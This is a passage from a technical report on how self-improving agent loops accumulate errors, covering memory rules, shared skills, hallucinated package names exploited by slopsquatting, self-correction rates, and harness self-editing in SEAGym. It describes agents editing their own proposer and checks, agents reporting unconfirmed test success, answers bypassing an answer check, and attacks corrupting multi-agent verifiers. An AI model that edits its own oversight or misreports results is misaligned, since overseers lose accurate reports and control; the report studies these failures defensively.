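Suppose a missing unit has shrunk PostgreSQL's cache from an intended 4 GB to 32 MB, and the loop has adopted the change because of a lucky score. The machine has 16 GB of memory, most of it now free, so a later proposal raises work_mem, which limits how much memory one sorting operation can use, from 4 MB to 140 MB. If 100 queries sort data at once, they can take up 14 GB. The throughput might then look like this, in made-up units:

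| | work_mem of 4 MB | work_mem of 140 MB |
|---|---|---|
| 32 MB cache (the error) | 100 | 115 |
| 4 GB cache | 130 | 60 |

At first, correcting the cache would have raised throughput from 100 to 130. Once the loop has adopted the larger work_mem, the same correction lowers throughput from 115 to 60, because the cache and the sorts together need 18 GB and the machine runs out of memory. Undoing only the change to work_mem lowers throughput to 100. A loop that tests one change at a time would reject each step and stay at 115, although making both at once would give 130.

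The log will also contain a correct measurement showing that a 4 GB cache nearly halved throughput. A model that reads this may wrongly conclude that the workload doesn't benefit from a large cache.

Errors in prompts can become just as hard to remove. If a prompt wrongly states that a sales database stores prices in cents, the agent will divide every price by 100. A later round may add a script that multiplies the final figures by 100, so the answers come out right. Deleting the false statement would then make every answer 100 times too high.

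### The history shown to the model

Many loops give the model a record of earlier rounds as evidence for its next proposal. Rolling back the configuration usually leaves this record in place, so a false entry can affect proposals long after the change it describes has been undone.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) measured how flawed records affect later work. Agents tend to imitate the past runs they retrieve, including the mistakes. One agent tested, AgentDriver, plans a car's movements using similar past situations. It did worse when it stored its own runs than when the researchers replaced each stored run with a correct one. AgentDriver also performed well with a fixed memory of correct runs, but when the researchers added errors to that memory, its performance dropped sharply within 500 tasks. The agent was not storing anything new, so the initial errors were enough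 to cause the drop.

Accurate records can also cause errors. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which agents made mistakes by reusing experience on tasks it didn't fit.

### Rules and skills from past runs

Reading every past run takes many tokens, so some loops have a model condense the runs into skills or, as STELLAR does for Lustre, into rules. A rule often leaves out the evidence for it and the conditions under which it held. The false belief that one machine doesn't need Lustre's checksums could become a general rule that checksums are unnecessary, which a loop might then apply to other machines.

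New rules and skills don't always go through an acceptance test. The program Hermes Agent, for example, edits its skills without a test by default, according to *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026). In the same study, models rewrote expert-written skills for thirty rounds without feedback. Performance declined as the rewrites dropped parts of the original content, and restoring those parts brought it back, so a rewrite can do harm even if it adds no false statements.

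*SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build up skills over a series of tasks, found that incorrect early skills can substantially lower performance on later tasks. Correct skills can also become outdated. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes "skill shadowing", in which an agent reuses a procedure that once worked after its environment or goal has changed. The skill library doesn't retest the procedure before the agent uses it.

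### A changed proposer

Some loops, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, also edit the component that proposes changes. An error in that component can affect every later proposal.

An agent might change its log reader to show only the last 50 lines, which saves tokens and leaves the benchmark score unchanged. If the first error message usually appears further up, the agent will see the consequences of a fault but not its cause, and its later diagnoses will get worse. A fixed acceptance test can still reject the bad proposals that result, but the agent will make fewer good ones than it would have with the full log.

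### How a deleted rule comes back

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, explain that deleting a false rule may not be enough, because the error can reappear in a newly written one. They call this error reproduction and distinguish it from error propagation, in which an agent reuses a stored error.

Suppose a household robot's memory contains the bad rule "search all the cabinets before looking anywhere else". The error can reproduce as follows.

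1. Someone asks for a mug. The agent retrieves the rule, opens ten cabinets, and then finds the mug on the countertop.
2. The loop stores the run as a success. Several other runs go the same way.
3. An operator notices that the rule wastes time and deletes it.
4. A model looks for what the successful runs have in common and sees that they all began with the cabinets.
5. The model writes a new rule that tells the agent to start with the cabinets.

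The agent searched the cabinets in every successful run because it was following the old rule, but the search didn't cause any of the successes.

Wang and colleagues express the limits of deletion in a few equations. Let S be the set of stored rules, D the stored rules that descend from the false one, and M the records of past runs. If an operator deletes a set of rules R and changes nothing else, then

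S_new = S \ R, D_new = D \ R, and M_new = M,

where the backslash means "without". If R contains only the original rule, all its descendants remain. Deleting the descendants as well removes them from the store, but a model could still write the same rule again from the unchanged records.

Three probabilities determine how likely this is in one attempt to write a rule. Let q be the probability that the model reads at least one run made with a harmful rule in the agent's context. Let α be the probability that the new rule is also harmful in that case, and η the probability that the loop then stores it. The probability that the attempt adds a harmful rule to the store is at least

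q × α × η.

If q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and η is 0.5, at least one attempt in ten adds a harmful rule. An operator can reduce q by leaving out affected runs, or η by checking new rules before storing them. The formula covers a single attempt, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that harmful rules must multiply over time.

### Keeping the runs and discarding the guidance

Wang and colleagues propose a memory design called Anti-Persistence, which keeps records of runs and their outcomes but no rules inferred from them. The agent follows these steps for each new task.

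1. Look up the results of up to ten similar past attempts and use them to choose one of four modes.
2. Retrieve up to five past runs that suit the mode. The agent can read them directly, extract useful actions from successes, write a plan based on successes, or write a list of mistakes to avoid based on failures.
3. Attempt the task with the retrieved runs or the new guidance.
4. Store the run and its outcome, and discard the guidance.

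The agent usually chooses the mode with the highest value of

average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N / n),

where N is the number of similar attempts it found and n is how many of them used that mode. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 if the agent made an extra model call to write guidance. Similar and recent attempts count more towards the average. The second term gives less-used modes a chance. With ten similar attempts, a mode used twice gets a bonus of 0.54, while one used four times gets 0.38.

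This design prevents the agent from reusing a bad rule directly, but it doesn't fully prevent the error from recurring. Temporary guidance still affects what the agent does, and the agent stores the resulting run. A later model can infer the same mistake from that run.

### What the memory experiments found

Wang and colleagues tested the design with the models Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B-it. The benchmarks were ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). In each of ten iterations, the agents attempted 50 training tasks and updated their memories. Wang and colleagues then froze the memories and tested the agents on 60 to 134 held-out tasks, depending on the benchmark. They repeated each experiment three times.

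The table shows averages over all nine combinations of model and benchmark after the tenth iteration.

| What the agent keeps | Held-out success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Runs and outcomes, with temporary guidance | 59.9% | 9.3 |
| Runs and outcomes only | 53.5% | 9.5 |
| Inferred rules only | 49.0% | 10.2 |
| Runs and inferred rules | 49.3% | 9.5 |
| No memory | 40.6% | not reported |

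Anti-Persistence came first in seven of the nine combinations, in a comparison that included four other published agents. The paper's title somewhat overstates its results, because agents that kept only inferred rules beat the agent without memory in all nine combinations, and agents that kept both runs and rules beat it in eight. Extra memory did harm in a narrower sense, because agents that kept both averaged 4.2 percentage points less than those that kept only runs.

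Regular pruning did not solve the problem either. AutoRefine, which deletes the lowest-scoring fifth of its frequently used rules every two iterations, averaged 46.7%. It also writes and retrieves rules differently, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of deletion.

A more direct comparison used two versions of Anti-Persistence. Both wrote guidance for the current task, but one discarded it afterwards and the other stored it for later tasks.

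| Model and benchmark | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% | 28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% | 12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% | 6.7 |

Discarding the guidance helped in all four cases, and helped the weaker model more. Storing it was therefore harmful here, but these results don't explain why. The agents may have reused bad guidance, which would be propagation, or the stored guidance may have distracted them from more useful records.

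Wang and colleagues also looked at whether harmful rules lead to more harmful rules. They traced each new rule to its parents, the rules in the agent's context during the runs behind it. They flagged a rule if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on held-out tasks when they retrieved it than when they didn't. In most of the six settings, rules with a flagged parent were flagged more often than other rules. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

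Wang and colleagues state that this evidence shows an association but does not show that the parent rules caused the problem. For example, agents may retrieve certain rules mainly for difficult tasks. A rule about heating food and a later rule on the same subject could both look harmful because heating tasks are hard, even if both are correct.

The flags are also noisy, because a rule needed only three retrievals to qualify. If an agent usually succeeds on 43% of tasks, a harmless rule that it retrieves three times has about a 60% chance of getting a flag. The data lacked the group sizes needed to judge how uncertain the gaps are. Error reproduction is a plausible mechanism, but the experiments don't show how common it is.

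### When a stored rule is worth keeping

Discarding all guidance also discards correct guidance, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of their design. In a separate test, they gave Qwen3-Coder-Next 30 tasks from AppWorld. It solved 23% without any skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with incorrect versions of the same skills. The drop of about one task with incorrect skills could be chance in such a small test, but the gain of about five with correct skills shows how much a loop could lose by never keeping a good skill.

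Checking rules before storage produced mixed results. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new rule for agents that kept only inferred rules, success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence, success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Approval by another model is a weaker check than verification against a manual or a new measurement, so the drop doesn't rule out keeping rules that have passed a better check.

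Rules about system configurations are often easier to verify than advice on how to search a room. An operator can check in the manual whether MySQL 8.0 has a query cache, and can measure whether a setting speeds up a particular workload. It makes sense to store each rule with the version and workload it applies to, and to check it again when either changes. It is safer to rebuild advice that nobody can verify from past runs. *SkillFlow* found that compact, well-revised skills worked better than many separate fragments, which supports keeping the collection small.

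### Labelling records by origin

To apply different standards to different records, a loop needs to know where each one came from. A simple set of labels could look like this:

| Record | Origin | Use in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Run 41 took 212 seconds" | Measured by the benchmark | Evidence about the configuration in run 41 |
| "There is no query cache" | Copied from the MySQL 8.0 manual | Valid for that version |
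| "Run 41 was slow because the cache was too small" | Inferred by a model | A hypothesis to test |
| "All tests passed" | Reported by the agent | Unconfirmed until software finds the test run in the command trace |

Ordinary software should write these labels. If the model writes them itself, it can label a guess as a measurement.

The record of each run should also list the rules that were in the model's context. Wang and colleagues attached such lists to their records for analysis, and the lists remained after the agents had deleted the rules. An operator who finds a false rule can then look up the runs it may have affected and the rules that a model later wrote from those runs. The list shows only that the model had the rule available, not that it followed it. If every run includes the same general rule, the list won't narrow the search.

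In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied skills together with the other skills, software packages and online services they depend on. They found that the identity, version and origin of shared skills remain largely implicit. They recommend a manifest that states each type of dependency, and records similar to a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package a program uses. They also warn that reading only a skill's own text can miss security problems in its dependencies.

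### How react-codeshift spread

An error can spread far through shared skills, as the invented package name react-codeshift did. A package is reusable software that developers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, the security researcher Charlie Eriksen traced react-codeshift to a commit (a saved set of changes) of 17 October 2025 that added 47 skill files generated by a language model, apparently without human review.

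At least two of the files contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift with npx, a command that downloads a package from npm and runs it. No such package existed. The model had probably combined the names of two real tools for rewriting code, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

By January 2026, Eriksen had found the name in 237 GitHub repositories. Most were forks (copies of a whole repository), and about 100 of them still had the file in its original location. One user had copied the file into more than 30 repositories. Someone had translated it into Japanese, and another copy used a different download command with the same invented name. This count therefore measures how widely the file spread, but not how many people read the command or decided to use it.

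Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026 with a harmless package, before an attacker could. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five days. He attributes the first day's downloads to automated copying and security scanners, and the later ones to agents following the skill. He notes that other invented names usually get 60 to 100 downloads on the first day and none afterwards.

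His explanation is plausible, but the download counts can't prove it. npm's *numeric precision matters*, a 2014 explanation of its statistics, says that the counts include downloads by build servers, mirrors (servers that copy the registry) and robots that analyse packages. Mirrors usually fetch a version once, on the day of publication, so they explain the first day's downloads better than the later ones. The remaining 12 downloads could have come from agents, people who typed the command, automated builds or late scanners. Telling these apart would require records from the machines that downloaded the package.

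The counts also exclude attempts to install the package before it was registered. npm counts only successful downloads, so an agent that tried in November would have received an error and the attempt would not have been counted.

The original skill has been corrected, but not all of its copies have. A security audit dated 16 February 2026 in skills.sh's *react-modernization* (2026) already shows a command that runs the real jscodeshift. Tessl's *react-modernization*, which lists the skill from the original repository, shows the same correction. But the copy in SkillsCat's *react-modernization* still contained the invented name eight months after its last update. Even the corrected version received a security warning, because it downloads scripts from another repository each time it runs, and those scripts could change.

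Eriksen's account doesn't involve an optimisation loop, but a loop that imports shared skills could adopt the same command. If the agent worked around the failed download and finished its task, the problem might not show up in the score.

### How often models invent package names

Several studies have measured how often models invent package names. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2025) used 16 models from 2023 and 2024 to generate 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested ways to reduce the problem in eight models, some very small. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined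 coding models that run on a user's own computer.

| Study | Models | Package mentions that were invented |
|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | Commercial models, 2023–24 | 5.2% |
| Spracklen and colleagues | Open models, 2023–24 | 21.7% |
| Churilov | Five models, 2025–26 | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | Eight models, Python, no defence | 24.7% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | The same models with retrieval | 11.5% |
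| *Names Can Hurt* | Local coding models | about 11% |

The studies used different prompts and counting methods, so small differences between their results mean little. Overall, leading models invent fewer names than small ones, but they have improved little since the best commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, an open model in Churilov's cohort, did about as well as the commercial ones.

Counting invented names is prone to error. Churilov originally reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, which were too high partly because the count included correct import statements. Python code imports the package PyYAML as "yaml", for example, so a correct import can be mistaken for an invented package name. In *Names Can Hurt*, an automatic classifier flagged 21.7% of package mentions as hallucinated, but half of the flagged names existed on PyPI. The table counts only the other half.

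Low rates can still add up when a loop generates many files. In Churilov's test, between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. If each of 47 generated skill files had a 3% chance, independently of the others, the probability of at least one invention in the batch would be

1 − 0.97⁴⁷ ≈ 76%.

These models answered without looking anything up. In *Slopsquatting*, a report for the security company Trend Micro, Park found that coding agents invented roughly half as many names as models alone. An agent with live access to documentation and web search invented even fewer, but still some. Park tested the agents on only ten tasks, chosen because the models had invented the most names on them, so the results don't give a reliable rate for everyday work.

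### Why repeatable inventions are a security risk

Public registries usually let anyone register an unused name, and an attacker can predict which one to register if a model keeps inventing the same name. Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and found that 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions, while 39% never came back. Churilov found 104 names that all five models tested had invented, so one registration could affect users of several companies' models.

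Shared training text may explain some of these common errors, since tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name. Models may also apply a familiar naming pattern where it doesn't belong. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found that invented names for code repositories and skills are also predictable and shared across models and products.

An earlier case suggests that an invented package name can attract far more downloads than react-codeshift did. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package called huggingface-cli after models had repeatedly recommended that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, or more than 300 a day, compared with two or three a day for react-codeshift after its first day. Durnas adds in *What is Slopsquatting?* that Alibaba had copied the invented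 installation command into the instructions for one of its public repositories.

Registrations of invented names appear to be uncommon so far. Churilov found that 25 of 2,282 invented names, about 1%, were registered within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A registration doesn't reveal why someone chose the name, since researchers also reserve names to protect users, and Durnas acknowledges that attackers' intentions are hard to prove.

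Package names are harder for a loop to check than database parameters, because a stranger can add a package to a public registry but not a parameter to an installed copy of PostgreSQL. An invented dependency may cause only a failed installation today and run an attacker's code next month, without any change to the configuration. Once an attacker has registered the name, checking that it exists no longer catches the error. *Package Security Problems for AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents install packages without a person checking the name.

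A safer loop installs only packages from an approved list, at fixed versions, and adds a new one only after a person has reviewed it. The reviewer should check who published the package and when, as well as whether the name exists.

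## Whether errors grow or fade over many rounds

An error that a loop adopts can stay in the configuration, cause further errors, or disappear when a later round corrects it. Whether errors build up over many rounds depends on how often the loop adds them and how often it removes them.

### How quickly false adoptions add up

Suppose 10% of a loop's proposals are false and the acceptance test adopts 30% of those. Each round then has a 3% chance of a false adoption. If the rounds are independent, the chance of getting through 50 of them without one is

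(1 − 0.10 × 0.30)⁵⁰ = 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

On average, 50 rounds produce 1.5 false adoptions and 200 rounds produce six. After 23 rounds, at least one false adoption is more likely than not.

Better grounding and a stricter test both lower the risk. If only 5% of proposals were false and the test adopted 10% of those, the risk would fall to 0.5% per round. The chance of 50 clean rounds would rise to 78%, but the chance of 200 clean rounds would be only 37%.

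These figures count adopted false proposals. They don't measure damage, because a false proposal can contain a harmless or even useful setting, and they don't account for errors that later rounds may correct.

### Adding repair to the calculation

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe repair with a simple model. They studied language models that revise their own answers again and again, and treated each answer as either correct or incorrect. In each round, a correct answer becomes wrong with probability b, the break rate, and a wrong answer becomes correct with probability r, the repair rate. If a is the share of correct answers, the share after one more round is

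a_next = a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × r.

Accuracy stops changing when repairs balance breakages, which happens at

a_rest = r / (r + b).

The same calculation applies to the settings in a configuration. Suppose 90% of them are correct, and each round breaks 5% of the correct ones and repairs 20% of the wrong ones. The first round breaks 4.5% of all settings and repairs 2%, so accuracy falls to 87.5%. Accuracy keeps falling towards 0.20/(0.05 + 0.20), or 80%. The gap between accuracy and 80% shrinks by a quarter each round, so accuracy is 82.4% after five rounds and 80.6% after ten.

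Accuracy falls even though the repair rate is four times the break rate, because there are nine times as many correct settings to break as wrong ones to repair. Cutting the break rate to 1% moves the resting point to about 95%. To reach 95% with the original break rate, the loop would have to repair 95% of the wrong settings each round.

Another round helps only if it repairs more than it breaks, so (1 − a) × r must be greater than a × b. Rearranged, this gives the threshold

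r / b > a / (1 − a).

For accuracy to rise from 90%, the repair rate has to be more than nine times the break rate. At 98%, it has to be more than 49 times the break rate, so a loop that repairs 20% of its errors per round has to break less than about 0.4% of what works. A loop that improves a poor configuration can therefore damage a good one at the same repair and break rates.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives the accuracy after t rounds as

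Acc_t = Upp − αᵗ × (Upp − Acc₀),

where Acc₀ is the starting accuracy and Upp is the value it approaches. The model with break and repair rates leads to the same formula, with Upp = r/(r + b) and α = 1 − r − b.

### What happens when models revise their own answers

Liu and Meng measured both rates for seven models on mathematics problems and general multi-step reasoning questions. Repeated revision raised the accuracy of o3-mini by 3.4 percentage points and of Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. The other four models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. The three that did not lose accuracy all had break rates below 0.5%.

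The threshold explains why the limit is so low. If a model is 95% accurate and makes 0.5% of its correct answers wrong each round, it has to fix more than 9.5% of its wrong answers per round to improve.

Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model verified an answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's break rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% break rate can do this much damage because it applies in every round. If a model started at 90% accuracy and each of four rounds broke 2% of its correct answers and repaired nothing, its accuracy would fall by about 7 points.

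The new prompt made little difference to models that already broke very few answers. It prevented damage but did not produce large gains, which require a higher repair rate. Liu and Meng think raising this rate probably takes further training. The models in their test date from 2024 to early 2026, so current models may have better rates.

Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, notes that recent studies have found self-correction largely ineffective when a model has no outside evidence. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) discusses a blind spot that may partly explain this. Models can correct an error attributed to a user or a tool, but they often miss the same error in their own output. A loop in which one model writes the configuration and later checks it for faults may have the same weakness.

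The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a verifier grounded in outside evidence gives more reliable feedback for recovery. The system still has to locate the error and choose what to change or roll back. Correction can also do harm, as when a model unnecessarily changes a correct answer, which *CyberCorrect* (2026) calls overshoot. *CyberCorrect* also measures oscillation, a problem that the next section describes in a clinical study.

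In *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, three models repeatedly tried to repair their own programs on benchmarks that run the code, and whether they recovered from a failure depended mostly on the task. This casts doubt on the simple model's assumption that every error is equally easy to repair.

Such differences can greatly change the outcome. Suppose that, for half of the settings, a loop has a 40% chance per round of repairing each one that is wrong, and that it never repairs the other half. The average repair rate is still 20%. With 90% accuracy at the start and a break rate of 1%, the simple model predicts about 95% accuracy after 50 rounds. The true figure would be about 76%, because errors keep building up in the half that the loop never repairs.

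### Passing answers between models

Two studies from June 2026 measured what happens to false claims when one model's answer becomes another's input. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model received the question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. Software split the answers into single claims and scored them from 0 to 1 for hallucination, using reference facts and a language model as judge.

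In the three-model chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last, an amplification factor (the last score divided by the first) of about 0.64. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Jamshidi and colleagues tracked individual claims to find out why. From one model to the next, 35.2% of the claims were correct after revision and 19.4% became less wrong. Another 21.3% remained false and 7.3% got worse. The next model deleted 11.4% of the claims and overcorrected 3.8%, meaning it distorted or removed something true.

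Deleting claims can improve an answer's hallucination score without adding correct information. If four of an answer's ten claims are false, removing two of the false ones lowers the false share from 40% to 25%. Removing true claims as well makes the answer less informative. A single model with retrieved documents had a higher hallucination score than the chain (0.33 to 0.35, depending on the table), but also higher accuracy (0.80 to 0.82).

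The fall in hallucination may partly reflect the order of the models. The published averages imply that, in the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer and Llama-3-70B wrote the last one in the three-model chains. Llama might have hallucinated less than GPT-5.3 even without a chain. In a separate comparison of all six possible orders, chains that ended with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, while those that ended with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. The last model matters, so the main result can't show how much of the improvement came from revision. Jamshidi and colleagues planned chains of five and seven models but report no results for them.

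Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, studied groups instead of chains. Six agents answered 1,317 factual questions and exchanged answers over five rounds. Without interference, the amplification factor was 0.94, so hallucinations faded slightly. They grew under each of three attacks:

| Condition | Amplification factor |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.94 |
| Two agents spread matching false claims | 1.12 |
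| One agent introduces false claims in the first round | 1.28 |
| The verifier tends to accept false claims | 1.45 |

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. With the corrupted verifier, for example, a table of separate rounds shows the hallucination rate rising from 0.089 to 0.164, a factor of 1.84 instead of 1.45. In another test without a defence, the rate rose from 0.082 after one round to 0.161 after ten. The five-round result in that test matches the figures for groups under attack, so it probably doesn't show how an undisturbed group would behave.

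Jamshidi also tested a defence that checks claims against outside evidence, gives less weight to unreliable agents and temporarily excludes the worst ones. It lowered the hallucination rate under attack from 0.118 to 0.072. The evidence check alone lowered it to 0.089, a larger drop than either of the other measures produced alone.

The defence became less useful as the verifier made more mistakes. When random errors affected 30% of the verifier's decisions, the hallucination rate was 0.119, about the same as with no defence. At 40%, it was 0.142, which was worse than with no defence. An optimisation loop with an unreliable evaluator could have the same problem, because it would reject sound corrections and adopt false proposals.

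### How a configuration differs from an answer

In these chains and groups, a model writes a whole new answer each time, which gives it another chance to correct every claim. A loop that changes a configuration usually edits one part and carries the rest forward. Suppose a configuration has 100 settings and the loop revises one at random each round. Even if half of the revisions to wrong settings fixed them, a particular error would have a 0.5% chance of being fixed in each round and a 78% chance of surviving 50 rounds. Working settings would also break more slowly, so the long-run share of wrong settings might not change, but each error would last much longer.

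Removing an error from a configuration can also lower the score if the loop has tuned other settings to suit it, as with the database cache and sorting memory in the previous section. Removing a false sentence from an answer rarely has this effect. But an optimisation loop can test a change on a real system and reject it, which a chain of models without outside evidence can't do.

The chains more closely resemble loops that repeatedly rewrite prompts, notes or skills. Those rewrites can remove useful details along with errors, as happened to the expert-written skills in the previous section.

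### What happened in SEAGym

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for agents that change their own harness, is closer to a real optimisation loop. Its main experiments used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), which can edit everything from prompts to tools and control code. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

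A run worked as follows.

1. The agent attempted a batch of training tasks.
2. AHE read the records of those attempts and edited the harness.
3. The next batch ran with the edited harness. The environment had no acceptance test at this point.
4. After every pass through the 80 training tasks, SEAGym tested a frozen copy of the agent on 35 validation tasks. AHE never saw the results.
5. After five passes, SEAGym also tested the agent on 55 other held-out tasks.

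Zheng and colleagues varied the number of training tasks that AHE studied before each edit. The total number of training attempts stayed the same.

| Tasks per update | Updates | Validation success | Success on other held-out tasks | Tokens for analysis per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 37.1% → 22.9% | 38.2% → 23.6% | 310,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 40.0% → 57.1% | 40.0% → 49.1% | 200,000 |
| 40 | 10 | 37.1% → 40.0% | 41.8% → 43.6% | 80,000 |
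| 80 | 5 | 42.9% → 25.7% | 41.8% → 25.5% | 40,000 |

With 80 tasks per update, training success stayed between 40% and 45% in all five passes, while both held-out results fell by more than 16 points. An operator who watched only the training score would have missed this decline.

Zheng and colleagues blame the amount of evidence in each update. AHE used 3 to 4 million tokens per update regardless of the batch size, so with 80 tasks it could examine each one only briefly. In the last update, it found that 25 of 29 failed exam answers had bypassed an answer check, and it extended the check. The same batch contained unrelated failures on tasks that had worked before. In one of these, the agent had to recover a password and hallucinated the result from partial data.

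The timing of the measurements suggests another cause. Each training score measures the harness before an update and the validation score measures it afterwards, so the last training score of 43.8% does not reflect the fifth update. The final version had faults in its message format, and when Zheng and colleagues continued training from it, 26 of the first 80 attempts ended in errors. If about 42% of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded, the errors would lower the score by about 14 points, which is most of the fall. The result may therefore be due more to a faulty last update than to overfitting (learning changes that suit only the training tasks).

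### One wrong message format

A similar fault nearly ruined the most successful run, which used 20 tasks per update. AHE had added code that inserted reminders into the conversation while the model worked. The software running the agent accepted only messages with their text inside a separate block. The new code formatted its reminders differently, so the software stopped with an error before the agent could finish its task.

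Zheng and colleagues later ran saved versions of the agent on the same 80 training tasks.

| Version | Tasks solved | Attempts that ended in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 34 | 4 |
| After 4 updates | 38 | 7 |
| After 8 updates | 37 | 8 |
| After 12 updates | 42 | 6 |
| After 16 updates | 6 | 66 |
| After 20 updates | 43 | 5 |

Update 19 changed the message type but left the content as plain text, so it did not solve the problem. Update 20 put the text into the required block. Success on the current batch then rose from 1 of 20 tasks to 10.

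Constant break and repair rates can't describe this sequence. At least 36 of the 42 working tasks failed between the twelfth and sixteenth updates, and 38 of the 74 unsolved tasks worked again by the twentieth. The tasks failed and recovered together because they all depended on the same code.

A smoke test like the one in HarnessX would probably have caught the wrong format. Even a simple comparison with the incumbent would have rejected a version that solved 6 tasks instead of 42.

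Other runs had similar faults. In the run with 10 tasks per update, every task in one batch failed because a configuration file used the parameter max_interventions before the code supported it. In the run with 40 tasks per update, a whole batch failed because the configuration file used the name max_repetitions instead of max_iterations, the name used in the code. In the most successful run, the code for recovering from tool errors did not work until update 14 because it tried to read a field that did not exist.

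Zheng and colleagues don't classify these faults as hallucinations, and some may be ordinary programming mistakes. But each involves a false assumption about the software, much like the invented database parameters in earlier sections. Most caused visible errors, so AHE had a chance to repair them.

Repair still depended on when the run ended. The most successful run got the correct message format in the last of its 20 updates, so stopping one update earlier would have left it with a badly broken agent. In a separate run that trained only on exam questions, the agent solved 47.3% of the held-out tasks after 12 updates. Later updates added more answer checks, which inserted messages in the wrong format. The last update was meant to correct the format, but the final version solved none of the validation or held-out tasks.

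Zheng and colleagues think that a mixture of tasks helps an agent recover because it exposes the agent to a wider range of failures. That is plausible, but they ran each setting only once, and one late repair decided much of the outcome. The same uncertainty affects the comparison of batch sizes. All four runs started with the same harness, yet its validation score ranged from 37.1% to 42.9%, so random variation alone can produce differences of several points.

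Even in the successful run, the final harness failed four training tasks that the initial one had solved, though it solved 13 additional ones.

### What makes errors fade or grow

Errors tend to fade when they cause visible failures, when the loop can trace those failures to the right component, and when an independent test rejects most harmful changes. The wrong message format causes a visible failure, but turning off Lustre's checksums makes the application run faster and causes no test to fail. The repair rate for errors like this is close to zero, so they accumulate as in the simple case at the start of this section, however well the loop repairs other errors.

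Errors are more likely to grow in number when one of them affects the evaluator, the code that every task uses, or the component that proposes repairs. Such an error can raise the break rate or lower the repair rate for everything else. Error reproduction has a similar effect because it brings back errors that the loop had already removed.

Changes outside the loop can also make a configuration perform worse. Zheng and colleagues ran the harness that AHE developed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on other models. On the held-out tasks, it raised GLM-5.1's success rate by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. These differences amount to only a few tasks, but they suggest that the whole configuration is worth retesting after an upgrade to the underlying model.

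An operator can estimate the break and repair rates by running the same tasks before and after a set number of rounds. To show with 95% confidence that a loop breaks less than 0.5% of working tasks, the operator needs about 600 tasks that worked before and no breakages among them. Each task also has to be run several times to separate real breakages and repairs from chance.

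## Finding corrupted settings, rolling back and stopping

An operator who suspects that a loop has adopted errors should first pause it and save the configuration, the log, the stored rules and the test results. If the loop keeps running, it can overwrite the evidence. The operator can then look for warning signs, audit the settings, and decide which version to restore.

### Warning signs

The clearest warning sign is a held-out score that falls while the loop's own score stays level or rises. *RSI-Opt* (2026) recorded this in a loop that builds up a playbook and a code library for training neural networks. The scores below are in standard deviations above the result of a fixed training recipe.

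| Tasks | Before the loop | After generation 1 | After generation 3 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by the loop | 10.48 | 11.49 | 13.91 | 14.33 |
| Held-out machine-learning tasks | 8.71 | 9.75 | 7.51 | 8.23 |

An operator who saw only the first row would have thought the loop was still improving. These results come from Claude Opus 5.5, which also wrote the playbook. With GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1, an agent using the final playbook still did better overall on held-out tasks than an agent without the playbook, so the decline doesn't mean everything in the playbook is wrong.

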